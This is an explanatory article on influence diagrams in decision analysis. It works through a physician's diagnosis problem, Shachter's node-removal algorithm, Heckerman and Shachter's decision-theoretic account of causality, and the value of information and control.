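# Influence diagrams and the value of information and control

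## A diagnosis problem drawn and solved as an influence diagram

An influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. It shows what the decision maker can choose, what is uncertain, what she will know at each choice and what she values. With the probabilities and utilities filled in, the diagram specifies the problem completely, and a computer can use it to find the best course of action. Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, a branch of operations research that helps people make hard choices under uncertainty. Ronald Howard and James Matheson developed them in the 1970s and early 1980s, and in 1986 Ross Shachter showed how to solve one directly. David Heckerman and Shachter built a theory of causality on them in 1995. Tom Everitt and colleagues at DeepMind have since used them to predict what a trained system has an incentive to do.

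In a 2011 review, Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy called influence diagrams a "de facto standard" for decision problems of this kind. Borgonovo, Jose and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty years of decision analysis in operational research*, still treat them as one of the field's main graphical models, alongside the older decision tree. A small example is enough to show how they work.

### The physician's problem

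This case comes from Shenoy (2009), in *Decision Trees and Influence Diagrams*. A physician must decide whether to treat a patient for a disease, D. The disease can cause a pathological state, P, which can cause a symptom, S. The physician sees only the symptom. Ten percent of patients have D. P occurs in 80% of patients with D and 15% of those without it. S occurs in 70% of patients with P and 20% of those without it. Given whether the patient has P, the symptom does not depend on the disease.

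How good each outcome is depends on the treatment, the disease and the pathological state:

| | D and P | P without D | D without P | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Do not treat | 0 | 2 | 1 | 10 |

These numbers are utilities, scores for how much the physician prefers one outcome to another. The expected utility of a choice is the average of the utilities it might lead to, each weighted by its probability, and the standard advice is to make the choice with the highest expected utility. Suppose the physician knew that a patient had P and thought D as likely as not. Treating would then have an expected utility of 8 (halfway between 10 and 6), and not treating would have an expected utility of 1. In fact she knows only S, so she needs a policy, which is a rule that gives a choice for each thing she might observe. The four possible policies are to treat everyone,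 treat no one, treat only patients with the symptom, or treat only patients without it.

The older way to find the best policy is to draw a decision tree, in which each path represents a possible sequence of events. The symptom comes first because the physician sees it before she chooses. Her choice comes next, followed by P and D. The tree has 16 paths, each ending in a utility. To solve it, one works back from the tips, taking the average utility at every chance fork and the best branch at every choice. Howard Raiffa, whose textbook popularized the technique, called this "averaging out and folding back".

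The tree's probabilities must follow the order in which facts come to light: the chance of the symptom, then of P given the symptom, then of D given both. Medical knowledge usually runs the other way, from disease to symptom, so finishing the tree requires first multiplying out all eight combinations of D, P and S, then adding and dividing. The chance of the symptom is .0560 + .0945 + .0040 + .1530 = .3075. The chance of P given the symptom is .1505/.3075, or .4894, and the chance of D given both is .0560/.1505, or .3721. Shenoy objects that this mixes up stating a problem with solving it, when only the solving is easy to automate. Trees also grow exponentially. With n two-valued variables there are 2ⁿ paths, so a problem with 50 variables would need more than a thousand trillion.

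### The diagram

The influence diagram of the same problem has three oval nodes for the chance variables D, P and S, a rectangle for the decision to treat, T, and a diamond for the utility, U. Its six arrows are D → P, P → S, S → T, T → U, P → U and D → U.

The meaning of an arrow depends on the node it enters. An arrow into a chance node means that the node's probabilities are given for each value of the variable at the arrow's tail. D has no incoming arrow, so it has an unconditional probability of 10%, while P has one probability for patients with D and another for patients without it. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which means that the decision maker knows the value of the variable at its tail when she chooses. An arrow into the value node means that the utility depends on the variable at its tail.

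The missing arrows matter as much as the ones drawn. No information link runs from D or P to T, so the physician has to choose a treatment without knowing either, even though both are upstream of her decision. There is also no arrow from T to D or P, because in this model treatment affects how well a patient in a given condition fares but does not change the condition.

The numbers in the problem go into the diagram without any prior arithmetic. They determine the whole joint distribution because the graph is acyclic, meaning that no path along the arrows returns to its starting point. Shachter proved this in *Intelligent Probabilistic Inference*, an early paper that went online in 2013. The nodes of an acyclic graph can always be ordered so that every arrow points forward, and multiplying their conditional probabilities together gives exactly one joint distribution. Here it is P(D) · P(P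 | D) · P(S | P).

Problems with several decisions need one more convention, which Howard and Matheson called no forgetting. At each decision, the decision maker remembers her earlier decisions and everything she knew when she made them. If the physician later had to choose whether to operate, S and T would both have information links into that second decision, even if the diagram didn't show them.

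Even before it contains any numbers, a graph like this shows which variables can give information about which others. The test is d-separation, which examines every path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, when some of the other variables are already known. A known variable blocks a path if it is in the middle of a chain or is the common source of two arrows. A variable where two arrowheads meet blocks the path unless it or something downstream of it is known. If every path is blocked, learning one of the two variables gives no further information about the other, whatever the probabilities are.

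In the diagnosis graph, D and S lie on the chain D → P → S. While P is unknown, the chain is open, and seeing the symptom raises the probability of disease from 10% to about 20%. If a laboratory test determined P, the symptom would give no further information about D. The other paths between D and S run through the value node, where arrowheads meet, and they stay closed because nobody has yet seen the outcome.

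People find it odd how two causes behave when their arrows point to the same node. Shachter gives an everyday example in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*. A visitor starts to sneeze at a friend's house. She may have a cold, or she may be allergic to a cat in the house. The two possibilities are unrelated until she sneezes. After that, scratches on the furniture make a cat more likely and so a cold less likely.

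A missing arrow means independence, but an arrow only means that dependence is possible. In Shachter's example, a prize depends on two coin spins, so there is an arrow from each coin to the prize. If both coins are fair and the prize is won when they match, you learn nothing about the prize from seeing only one coin.

### Where the diagrams came from

Howard, Matheson and colleagues (2006), in *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date the first use of influence diagrams to 1973, when they were modelling political conflicts in the Persian Gulf to measure the value of information gathered by the US Defense Intelligence Agency. There were too many scenarios for a tree. They first thought of the diagram as a way to get smaller trees that needed fewer probabilities, then found that it also helped analysts, experts and policy makers talk to one another.

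The first full description was a 1976 report from the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), *Development of Automated Aids for Decision Analysis*, by Allen Miller, Miley Merkhofer, Howard, Matheson and Thomas Rice. In 1981, Howard and Matheson followed it with a technical report that presented the diagram as a formal description that computers could process and that people "in all walks of life" could easily understand. A collection on decision analysis printed the 1981 report in 1984, but no journal published it until it appeared in *Decision Analysis* as Howard and Matheson's *Influence Diagrams* (2005). Before then, readers had to go to some trouble to find a copy, as Horvitz (2005) wrote in *From the Guest Editor*.

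Howard came to regret the name "influence diagram". According to the *Handbook of Decision Analysis*, he now calls a graph that holds only uncertainties a "relevance diagram" and one that also holds decisions and values a "decision diagram". His reason is that an arrow between two uncertain events means that knowing about one is relevant to knowing about the other, not that the first influences the second. The arrow D → P supports his point, because Bayes' rule can reverse it without changing any joint probability, and the reversed arrow would not mean that the pathological state causes the disease. Shachter likewise warned in an early paper that the arrows "do not represent causality", and he and Heckerman later explained what it would take for them to do so.

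Researchers disagree about how much influence diagrams mattered to artificial intelligence. Judea Pearl's *Influence Diagrams—Historical and Personal Perspectives*, one of the pieces that *Decision Analysis* commissioned to mark the reprint, says they had "only mild influence" on research into automated reasoning. Pearl argues that this was because the original work gave no formal basis for the features that make graphs useful to a machine, such as explicit independencies and efficient inference. Researchers instead adopted Bayesian networks (also called belief networks), which are in effect influence diagrams with only chance nodes. Craig Boutilier's *The Influence of Influence Diagrams on Artificial Intelligence*, however, credits Howard and Matheson with a "substantial impact".

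Pearl and Boutilier are partly writing about different things, Pearl about reasoning from evidence and Boutilier about AI research on making decisions. On reasoning, Pearl's account holds up well. Shachter, who had good reason to favour influence diagrams, also writes that computer scientists and statisticians came to these graphs through work by Pearl and others in the 1980s, and that influence diagrams have not become as popular as belief networks. But the gap Pearl describes did not last long, because Shachter supplied an efficient procedure in 1986.

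### Shachter's algorithm

At first, analysts solved an influence diagram by converting it into a decision tree. In his 1983 Stanford dissertation, Scott Olmsted proposed solving the diagram directly, and Shachter gave the idea a sound mathematical basis. Shachter's *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (1986) gives an algorithm that finds the best policy for any well-formed diagram. The algorithm uses four operations to remove nodes one at a time until only the value node is left, adjusting the numbers so that the maximum expected utility stays the same.

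Barren node removal is the simplest. A chance or decision node with no arrows going out of it cannot affect the utility, so it can go. (The exception is a chance variable that someone has already observed, since it still carries evidence.)

Arc reversal turns round an arrow between two chance nodes. Suppose there is an arrow from X to Y. Let A be the parents that only X has, B the parents they share, and C the parents, other than X, that only Y has. The new probabilities for Y come from averaging over X, and those for X come from Bayes' rule:

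P(Y | A, B, C) = Σₓ P(X = x | A, B) · P(Y | X = x, B, C)

P(X | Y, A, B, C) = P(X | A, B) · P(Y | X, B, C) / P(Y | A, B, C)

Reversing the arrow from X to Y makes each node inherit the other's parents. The reversal is legal only if no other directed path leads from X to Y, since such a path would form a cycle with the new arrow from Y to X.

Chance node removal applies when a chance node's only outgoing arrow goes to the value node. The algorithm replaces the utility with its expected value over that variable, and the variable's parents become parents of the value node.

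The algorithm can remove a decision node when the node's only outgoing arrow goes to the value node and the decision maker knows all the other parents of the value node when she chooses. For each combination of values she could observe, the algorithm picks the alternative with the highest utility, records that alternative as the policy, and keeps its utility.

One of these steps is always available, and the proof needs both acyclicity and no forgetting. If the decision maker has not observed a chance variable by the last decision, then under no forgetting she had not observed it at any earlier decision either, so its arrows go only to chance nodes and the value node. Because the graph has no cycles, at least one of those chance nodes has none of the others upstream of it. The arrow to that node is therefore the only directed path to it from the variable, and can be reversed. Repeating this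 leaves the variable pointing only to the value node or to nothing, so it can be removed. Once all the unobserved variables are gone, the value node depends only on the last decision and what the decision maker knows when making it. That decision can then be removed, and the one before it becomes the last.

### The case solved

In the diagnosis problem, the physician does not observe D or P, so both must be removed before T, and S is removed last. Shenoy removes them in the order D, P, T, S.

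D still has an arrow to P, so the first step is to reverse it. The probability of P becomes .10 × .80 + .90 × .15 = .215. By Bayes' rule the probability of disease is .080/.215 = .3721 for patients with P and .020/.785 = .0255 for patients without it. D now points only to the value node, and averaging it out leaves a utility that depends on the treatment and on P alone:

| | P | No P |
|---|---|---|
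| Treat | 7.4884 | 4.1019 |
| Do not treat | 1.2558 | 9.7707 |

The top left entry, for example, is 10 × .3721 + 6 × .6279.

Next is P, which has an arrow to S. Reversing it gives the symptom a probability of .215 × .70 + .785 × .20 = .3075. The probability of P is then .4894 for patients with the symptom and .0931 for patients without. These are the figures that the tree needed before anyone could draw it; here they turn up in the course of the solution. Averaging out P leaves a utility that depends on the treatment and the symptom:

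| | Symptom | No symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 5.7593 | 4.4173 |
| Do not treat | 5.6033 | 8.9776 |

The physician knows S when she chooses, so T can be removed by taking the larger number in each column. The resulting policy is to treat if and only if the patient has the symptom. Averaging over the symptom then gives .3075 × 5.7593 + .6925 × 8.9776 = 7.988, the highest expected utility she can attain.

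The policy's advice to treat patients with the symptom is less secure than its advice not to treat patients without it. Treating a patient with the symptom is better by less than 0.2 points, while leaving a patient without the symptom untreated is better by more than four and a half. Based on the first of the two tables, treatment is better when the probability of P is above about 47.6%, and the symptom brings it to 48.9%. A slightly lower estimate of how often P produces the symptom would therefore reverse the advice to treat.

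### Compared with trees, and with newer methods

Shenoy counted 59 arithmetic operations for the tree, 30 of them to prepare the probabilities, even with identical subtrees merged, and 49 for the diagram. The diagram saves ten operations because each of its two reversals involves only two neighbouring variables, whereas preparing the tree's probabilities involves the joint distribution of all three. The saving is trivial here, but in a problem with dozens of variables the full joint distribution is impractical to compute, while local steps may still be practical.

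The method does some unnecessary arithmetic. Reversing the arrow from P to S requires dividing by .3075, and the last step undoes this by multiplying by .3075. Shenoy traces this to the rule that every intermediate result must be a proper influence diagram, with a conditional probability for every chance node. His own valuation networks drop that rule. Reversals can also add arrows, since each node takes on the other's parents. All legal orders give the same answer, but a poor one can make the tables much larger and take much more work.

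Four decades later, solvers often use a different method. *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams* (Terho, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) describes how recent methods turn the diagram into an optimisation problem for general-purpose software. One such method assigns a variable, either 0 or 1, to each pairing of an observation with an alternative. The diagnosis problem would have four of these variables, including one for "treat if the symptom is present", and exactly one variable must equal 1 for each observation. The probability and utility of each of the 16 paths are fixed in advance. The software looks for the settings that maximise the sum of probability times utility over the paths those settings allow.

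One reason for the change is that Shachter's algorithm assumes no forgetting, an assumption that fails whenever one doctor makes the first decision and another, with incomplete notes, makes the second. Steffen Lauritzen and Dennis Nilsson introduced diagrams without that assumption in 2001, and the optimisation methods handle both kinds. They can also maximise quantities other than expected utility, such as the average over the worst few percent of outcomes. Large diagrams are still difficult to solve, but Terho and colleagues propose a formulation that is much faster than earlier ones on diagrams whose variables have many possible values and whose structure does not repeat from period to period.

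An influence diagram works best when every scenario contains the same variables, as all 16 do here. Trees have a clear advantage in asymmetric problems, where what the decision maker can do or learn later depends on what she did earlier. Many real problems are like this. Shachter describes a patient who may have a brain biopsy before she decides on treatment. In a tree, the branch without the biopsy has no fork for its result. The diagram needs a node for the result in every case, so the modeller gives it an extra value, "not available". One such value does little harm, but Shenoy finds the diagram awkward and inefficient for very asymmetric problems, and researchers have devised several extensions to address this.

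## Heckerman and Shachter's definition of cause in a treatment recommendation

The physician in the diagnosis problem could affect how well a patient fared but not what was wrong with him. Usually a decision maker wants to change something, and she needs some idea of what causes what to predict what will change. Decision analysts nevertheless avoided causal language for years. Shachter and Heckerman write in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control* that it was "taboo". Researchers in other fields used it freely but built their theories on undefined causal notions. In *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, Heckerman and Shachter (1995) set out to define cause using only concepts already in decision theory.

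### Acts, states and consequences

Heckerman and Shachter start from Leonard Savage's 1954 account of a decision. An act is something the decision maker can choose. A state of the world describes everything relevant that she cannot choose, and a consequence is anything that may happen to her. In Savage's example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be bad. Breaking it into the bowl gives him a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and no omelet if it is bad. The act and the state together determine the consequence, so all the uncertainty is about the state.

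Heckerman and Shachter's own case is a doctor who recommends for or against a treatment (r). The patient then takes it or not (t), and recovers or not (c, for "cured"). Each of the two acts has four possible consequences, which makes 4² = 16 states of the world:

| State | If the doctor recommends it | If she recommends against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Complier, helped | takes it, recovers | skips it, stays ill |
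| 2. Complier, hurt | takes it, stays ill | skips it, recovers |
| 3. Complier, always recovers | takes it, recovers | skips it, recovers |
| 4. Complier, never recovers | takes it, stays ill | skips it, stays ill |
| 5. Defier, helped | skips it, stays ill | takes it, recovers |
| 6. Defier, hurt | skips it, recovers | takes it, stays ill |
| 7. Defier, always recovers | skips it, recovers | takes it, recovers |
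| 8. Defier, never recovers | skips it, stays ill | takes it, stays ill |
| 9. Always-taker, recovers | takes it, recovers | takes it, recovers |
| 10. Always-taker, does not | takes it, stays ill | takes it, stays ill |
| 11. Never-taker, does not | skips it, stays ill | skips it, stays ill |
| 12. Never-taker, recovers | skips it, recovers | skips it, recovers |
| 13. (impossible) | takes it, recovers | takes it, stays ill |
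| 14. (impossible) | takes it, stays ill | takes it, recovers |
| 15. (impossible) | skips it, stays ill | skips it, recovers |
| 16. (impossible) | skips it, recovers | skips it, stays ill |

A complier follows the doctor's advice and a defier does the opposite. Always-takers and never-takers ignore it. "Helped" means that the patient recovers only if he takes the treatment, and "hurt" that he recovers only if he doesn't. Nobody can observe the patient's actual state, because the doctor cannot give the same patient both recommendations.

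In states 13 to 16, the recommendation changes whether the patient recovers without changing whether he takes the treatment. The doctor believes this cannot happen and gives these states a probability of zero. This assumption would be false if some patients recovered simply because their doctor sounded hopeful.

### Unresponsive variables

A variable is unresponsive to a decision if, in every possible state, it would take the same value whatever the decision maker chose. Neither t nor c is unresponsive to r, because both change with the recommendation in state 1.

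The definition of cause needs a weaker notion as well. X is unresponsive to the decisions D in states limited by Y if the decisions cannot change X without also changing Y. Write X[S, D₁] for the value that X takes in state S under act D₁. The condition is that, for every possible state S and every pair of acts D₁ and D₂,

Y[S, D₁] = Y[S, D₂] implies X[S, D₁] = X[S, D₂].

Among the possible states, the patient does the same thing whatever the doctor recommends only in states 9 to 12. In each of these, c also stays the same, so c is unresponsive to r in states limited by t. The condition fails with t and c swapped, because in state 3 the patient recovers either way but takes the treatment only if the doctor recommends it.

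If a variable is unresponsive to a decision, the two are probabilistically independent, but the converse is false. Suppose you bet on the toss of a fair coin, and the person tossing it does not know your bet. Your chance of winning is one half whether you bet on heads or tails, so winning is independent of the bet. But winning is still responsive to the bet, because if the coin is going to land heads, you win by betting on heads and lose by betting on tails.

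With a limiting variable, unresponsiveness does not even imply independence. Patients who take the treatment on the doctor's advice are compliers and always-takers, while those who take it against her advice are defiers and always-takers. If compliers and defiers differ in health, the recommendation helps to predict recovery even when we know that the patient took the treatment. Heckerman and Shachter missed this in their 1994 conference paper, *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, and corrected it a year later.

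### What counts as a cause

A set of variables C is a cause of x with respect to the decisions D if x is unresponsive to D in states limited by C and C is minimal, meaning that the condition fails if you drop any member.

By this definition, t causes c with respect to r, because the recommendation r can change whether the patient recovers, but only by changing whether he takes the treatment. The recommendation is also a cause of c on its own, since nothing can respond to a decision that stays the same. But r and t together are not a cause of c, because either one is enough alone. State 3 shows that c does not cause t.

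Suppose a gene affects both how patients react to advice and how well the treatment works. The doctor's recommendation cannot change anyone's genes, so genotype is unresponsive to r and cannot be part of any cause. It has the same value under both recommendations, so adding it to a set of variables never rules anything out, and a minimal set will not contain it.

Heckerman and Shachter admit that this may seem unappealing, since we would like to say that the gene has something to do with the cure. They therefore add a decision that could change the gene, such as gene therapy. Genotype and r can then together be a cause of whether the patient takes the treatment, with respect to both the recommendation and the therapy. The therapy need not be available in practice, but anyone who makes the causal claim must say which decision they have in mind.

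### Repairing the diagram

An ordinary influence diagram can have an arrow with no corresponding effect. If the diagram of the treatment problem leaves out genotype, it needs an arrow from r to c in addition to r → t and t → c, because the recommendation still carries information about the patient. The extra arrow looks like an effect of the recommendation that bypasses the treatment, but there is no such effect. A diagram can also lack an arrow where there is a cause. If a diagram of the coin bet shows only the bet and whether you win, it needs no arrow between them because they are independent, even though the bet causes the win.

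Heckerman and Shachter fix both faults with mapping variables. The mapping variable t(r) represents how t depends on r, and its four values are complier, defier, always-taker and never-taker. Together, r and t(r) determine t. Similarly, c(t) represents whether the treatment would help the patient, hurt him or make no difference, in which case he would either recover regardless of treatment or not recover at all.

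An always-taker who recovers may have recovered because of the treatment, or he might have recovered without it. The table cannot distinguish these cases, because no recommendation would stop him from taking the treatment. For c(t) to be well defined, the problem must therefore include a decision that can force t to either value. Judea Pearl, whose theory of causality uses such decisions throughout, called them atomic interventions and took the idea as basic, without defining it.

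Heckerman and Shachter show why the term "atomic intervention" needs a definition. Suppose we want to know whether being wealthy makes a person happy, and we can give him a large sum of money and tell him it is stolen. The gift is an atomic intervention on his wealth if he doesn't care where the money came from. Most people would care, and then the gift affects their happiness directly as well as through their wealth. So we have to know something about causes before we can tell whether an intervention is atomic.

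Heckerman and Shachter's definition uses unresponsiveness instead. A decision is an atomic intervention on x if x responds to it, every other uncertain variable is unresponsive to it in states limited by x, and its options are to do nothing or to set x to any one of its values. The decision in the stolen money example is not an atomic intervention on wealth because happiness can change even if wealth does not.

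An influence diagram is in canonical form if every uncertain variable that responds to a decision is downstream of a decision and is a deterministic function of its parents. Putting the treatment problem into this form requires adding a decision, t̂, that can force t. The parents of t are then r, t̂ and the mapping variable t(r, t̂), and the parents of c are t and the mapping variable c(t). Genotype has arrows to both mapping variables, which explains why advice and recovery remain related among patients who took the treatment. The diagram no longer has the misleading arrow from r to c. In the coin problem, the mapping variable represents which bet would win, and the diagram now includes the missing arrow from the bet to the win.

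Using a mapping variable requires more probabilities. Two are enough to specify how likely a patient is to take the treatment under each recommendation, but t(r) has four values and needs three. In general, if x has m values and its causes have n possible combinations of values, the mapping variable can have up to mⁿ values. With it, the decision maker can calculate the value of learning or controlling how a variable would respond, as well as the value of learning what is already settled.

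Heckerman and Shachter also define a diagram with weaker requirements, the causal influence diagram. It must correctly show what decisions can change and through which variables, but its uncertain variables need not be deterministic. The diagnosis diagram would meet these requirements even if the arrow from disease to pathological state were reversed, since treatment affects neither. Everitt and colleagues later found the requirements too weak for their purpose.

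### Pearl's equations

In Pearl's theory, each variable x has a structural equation,

x = f(Pa(x), x̂, ε),

where Pa(x) stands for the parents of x in the causal graph, x̂ is the atomic intervention on x, and ε is a random disturbance. Heckerman and Shachter prove that canonical form yields these equations when every variable has its own atomic intervention, there are no other decisions, and the parents of x together with x̂ are a cause of x. The disturbance turns out to be a mapping variable, which says how x would respond to its parents and to the intervention.

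This makes Pearl's terms more definite. He requires the disturbances to be "exogenous", which now means unresponsive to the decisions. He also requires them to be independent of each other. Mapping variables need not be independent, which can reduce the number of probabilities needed. If r, t, c and genotype each have two values, the canonical diagram needs 13 probabilities and Pearl's version needs 31.

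Not every variable can always have its own intervention, either. In a sealed cylinder of gas with a movable top, one can set the pressure by putting weights on the top or set the volume by fixing the top in place, but one cannot do both at once.

### A counterfactual question

Suppose the doctor recommended the treatment, and the patient took it and recovered. How likely is it that the patient would have recovered if the doctor had recommended against it? Questions like this come up in legal arguments.

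To answer the question in canonical form, we make two copies of the recommendation and of everything that responds to it, one for what happened and one for what would have happened. The two copies share the mapping variables because these are unresponsive. We use what happened to learn about the mapping variables, which determine what would have happened.

Heckerman and Shachter give the method without numbers, so suppose that 60% of patients are compliers, 20% are always-takers and 20% are never-takers, and that in each group the treatment helps 50%, 20% would recover with or without it, and 30% would not recover either way. This patient took the treatment when the doctor recommended it, so the probability that he is a complier rather than an always-taker is 60/80, or 75%. Since he recovered, the probability that he would have recovered without the treatment is 20/70.

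If the doctor had recommended against the treatment, an always-taker would have taken it anyway and recovered. A complier would not have taken it, and would have recovered only if he didn't need it. The probability of recovery is therefore .25 + .75 × 20/70, or about 46%. For a new patient, recommending against the treatment gives only a 30% chance of recovery.

An ordinary influence diagram can be used to calculate the 30% but not the 46%. It shows that 70% of patients recover with the treatment and 20% without it, but other mixtures of patients also fit those figures. For example, if the treatment helped 70% of patients, hurt 20% and left 10% ill either way, the recovery rates would be the same, but the answer to the question would be 25%. No trial could distinguish the two mixtures, because the same patient can't be both treated and left untreated.

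### Objections and rival accounts

Heckerman and Shachter define cause relative to the decisions available, which they think makes causal claims clearer. For example, someone might believe that changing a person's chromosomes at conception would alter their risk of breast cancer, but that a sex-change operation at birth would not. For someone with that belief, gender causes breast cancer with respect to the first decision only, and saying that gender causes breast cancer without specifying a decision is too vague to be true or false.

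A geneticist might reasonably see this as a drawback, because whether a gene contributes to recovery seems to be a fact about the gene, not about anyone's options. Imagining a gene therapy does not fully solve the problem, because the answer then depends on the therapy. Shachter and Heckerman point out that if the therapy has a side effect on recovery, genotype and taking the drug no longer form a cause of recovery. The drawback matters little to someone who only wants to make a good choice, because she cannot use a cause that none of her decisions can affect. The companion paper *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality* argues that she also does not have to find a causal explanation for every correlation in her problem.

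The definition also assumes that people can answer restricted counterfactual questions, such as "would this turn out the same whatever I chose?" Heckerman and Shachter say that in their experience decision makers are comfortable with such questions. This is weak evidence, since people can be comfortable with a question and still answer it wrongly, and the mistake can't always be found from data. For example, no one could tell from a record of wins and losses on a fair coin that the choice of bet affected who won.

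The statistician Philip Dawid thinks that decision makers can do without counterfactuals. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (Dawid, 2020) gives the example of a person with a headache who is deciding whether to take aspirin. All she needs is a probability distribution for how long the headache will last if she takes it, and another if she does not. Both are hypothetical rather than counterfactual, because she has not acted yet. She does not need to know how the two outcomes would be related in the same person, which a mapping variable describes but no data can show.

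Dawid instead asks when data about other people can supply the two distributions. He adds a regime variable, which records whether someone imposed the treatment or it came about in the ordinary way. If the outcome is independent of the regime given the treatment, she can use ordinary records to predict what would happen if she acted. Those predictions are unreliable if, for instance, doctors tend to treat the sickest patients.

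Dawid is right that the extra structure is unnecessary for choosing an act. Heckerman and Shachter agree that an ordinary influence diagram is adequate for that purpose, and defend canonical form mainly as a way to answer counterfactual questions. The example above supports both positions, because the two mixtures of patients lead to the same recommendation but different answers about the patient who recovered. The wider debate continues. Dawid's earlier overview, *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014), compared the field to probability theory before Kolmogorov gave it agreed foundations. Thomas Richardson and James Robins, in *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023), have since related Dawid's account to the rival approach that gives each person a separate potential outcome for each treatment.

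In *Causality* (2018, revised 2020), the economist Pablo Schenone defines cause in terms of a decision maker's preferences. She can force any variables to particular values and then bet on the others. Her bets on a man's earnings may differ depending on whether she learns that he chose to get a degree or forces him to get one. One variable causes a second if forcing the first to a different value, with all other variables held fixed, changes how she would bet on the second.

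Schenone then proposes axioms for how her bets should fit together. One rules out causal cycles. Another requires each cause of a variable to provide information about that variable that its other causes do not. A third requires two variables to be independent given their causes if neither causes the other. Given some background assumptions, he proves that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when a single acyclic graph represents those preferences, with arrows from cause to effect. A fourth axiom gives the conditions for calculating causal effects from observed correlations. Schenone intends the axioms as rules for how an analyst ought to reason, not as a description of how people do.

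Because Schenone lets the decision maker force any variable, his notion of cause does not depend on which decisions are available. But it requires that forcing someone's innate ability to a new value make sense. He and Dawid also work with probabilities, whereas Heckerman and Shachter work with states. If a model leaves out the coin, the bet has no effect on winning in Schenone's or Dawid's account, even though it determines who wins each toss.

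## The value of knowing and of controlling a variable

The physician in the diagnosis problem sees only a symptom before she chooses. A laboratory test could give her more information, and a drug might prevent the pathological state. She can use an influence diagram to value either one by comparing her current decision problem with the one she would face afterwards.

### The value of information

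Howard introduced the idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966), which asked how much a company bidding for a contract should pay to learn the lowest rival bid. In an influence diagram, the value of information about a variable X is the difference between the best expected utilities of two diagrams. They are identical except that one has an added information link from X to the decision. For a single decision d with no other observations, it is

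Σₓ P(x) · max_d E[U | d, x] − max_d E[U | d].

In the first term, the decision maker can choose a different act for each value of X, while in the second she must choose one act for all of them. The difference cannot be negative, because she can ignore what she learns and do what she would have done anyway. It is zero if the same act is best for every value of X.

Howard imagined a clairvoyant who reveals X without error. The value of clairvoyance is an upper limit on the price of any test for X, as long as the test provides information about the outcome only through X. Someone who already knew X would learn nothing useful from such a test, so the test cannot be worth more than knowing X. An analyst can therefore reject a test priced above this limit without studying its accuracy.

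All this assumes that whoever gathers the information also makes the later decision. *The Value of Environmental Information without Control of Subsequent Decisions* (von Winterfeldt, Kavet and colleagues, 2012) points out that one agency often collects the information and another acts on it. An agency that pays for a test can end up worse off if an overcautious doctor treats too many patients in response to the results.

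### Pricing the diagnosis problem

We assume for now that each point of the physician's utility is worth $1,000. If she knew nothing about a patient, her best policy would be to treat no one, with an expected utility of .135 × 2 + .020 × 1 + .765 × 10 = 7.94. Knowing whether a patient has the symptom raises this to 7.988, so the information is worth 0.048 points, or $48 per patient. The gain is small because, for patients with the symptom, treatment is only slightly better than no treatment.

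| What she knows before choosing | Best expected utility | Gain over the symptom alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.940 | −0.048 |
| Symptom | 7.988 | 0 |
| Symptom and disease | 8.880 | 0.892 |
| Symptom and pathological state | 9.280 | 1.292 |
| All three | 9.420 | 1.432 |

If the doctor knew whether the patient had the pathological state P, she would treat only those who had it, and the symptom would no longer affect her decision. She should pay up to $1,292 for a perfect test for P and up to $892 for a perfect test for the disease D, but no more than $1,432 for both. This is less than the $2,184 sum of the separate values because the tests provide much of the same information. Once she knows P, learning D changes her choice only for the 2% of patients who have D without P. Treating each of them is 7 points better than not treating, so learning D adds an average of 0.14 points per patient,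 or $140.

Two pieces of information can also be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. In Howard's bidding problem, suppose the company's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to $1 million and the lowest rival bid anywhere from zero to $2 million, independently of the cost. With no further information, the company should bid $1.25 million, for an expected profit of $281,250. Learning the lowest rival bid is worth another $281,250, and learning its own cost is worth only about $10,400. Learning both is worth about $302,100, roughly $10,400 more than the sum of the two separate values, because the company can then undercut the lowest rival bid whenever that bid is above its cost and turn down every job that would lose money.

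### When the difference is a price

A gain in expected utility is a price only if the decision maker is risk-neutral, meaning that her utility is linear in money. For anyone else, the right price is the payment that would leave her as well off with the information as without it. One can find this price using certainty equivalents, where the certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount she values as much as the gamble.

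If the decision maker has an exponential utility function, U(x) = 1 − e^(−x/ρ), where ρ measures her tolerance for risk, subtracting a fixed payment from every outcome lowers her certainty equivalent by that payment. The price of information is therefore the amount by which getting it for free would raise her certainty equivalent. This doesn't hold for most other utility functions, because paying for the information can change her willingness to take the remaining risk. The analyst then has to search for the payment at which buying the information and deciding without it have the same expected utility.

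In *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, which won a 2025 prize for the best paper in decision analysis, Ali Abbas and Gordon Hazen consider two departments with the same exponential utility function. The first can do nothing or take a gamble with equal chances of winning or losing $1,000. The second can take a sure $1,000 or a gamble with a 90% chance of winning $2,000 and a 10% chance of losing $2,000. Each could learn the outcome of its gamble before choosing.

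If ρ is $3,000, the information is worth about $459 to the first department and $623 to the second, but it raises expected utility more in the first (by 0.142) than in the second (by 0.123). Choosing by the increase in expected utility would therefore give the information to the department that values it less. Abbas and Hazen prove that the two measures always give the same ranking across different problems only if utility is linear. In USC Viterbi's *Your Company Could be Buying the Wrong Information* (2026), Abbas says that most people use the increase in expected utility, partly because it is simpler to calculate.

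Prices also have a practical advantage. If utility is linear or exponential and a department's payoffs are independent of the rest of the organisation's, headquarters can leave the calculation to the department, because the department's price is also the right price for the whole organisation.

### What nobody can know in advance

Some questions about the value of information make no sense as they stand. Shachter uses Raiffa's example of an oil wildcatter, who must decide whether to pay for a seismic test and then whether to drill. She can ask what it would be worth to know how much oil there is, but not what it would be worth to know her drilling cost before she decides whether to drill, because the cost depends on that decision. If a clairvoyant told her the cost would be zero and she then drilled, the clairvoyant would be wrong. In the diagram, an information link from the cost to the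 decision would complete a cycle.

A better question is how much it is worth to know what the cost would be if she drills. Canonical form allows this question because it has a separate variable for that cost, which her decision does not affect. Suppose that the well would bring in $100,000 on average and that drilling would cost either $60,000 or $120,000, with equal probability. Without more information, she should drill, for an expected profit of $10,000. If she knew the cost in advance, she would drill only when it was low, for an expected profit of $20,000. Knowing the cost in advance is therefore worth $10,000.

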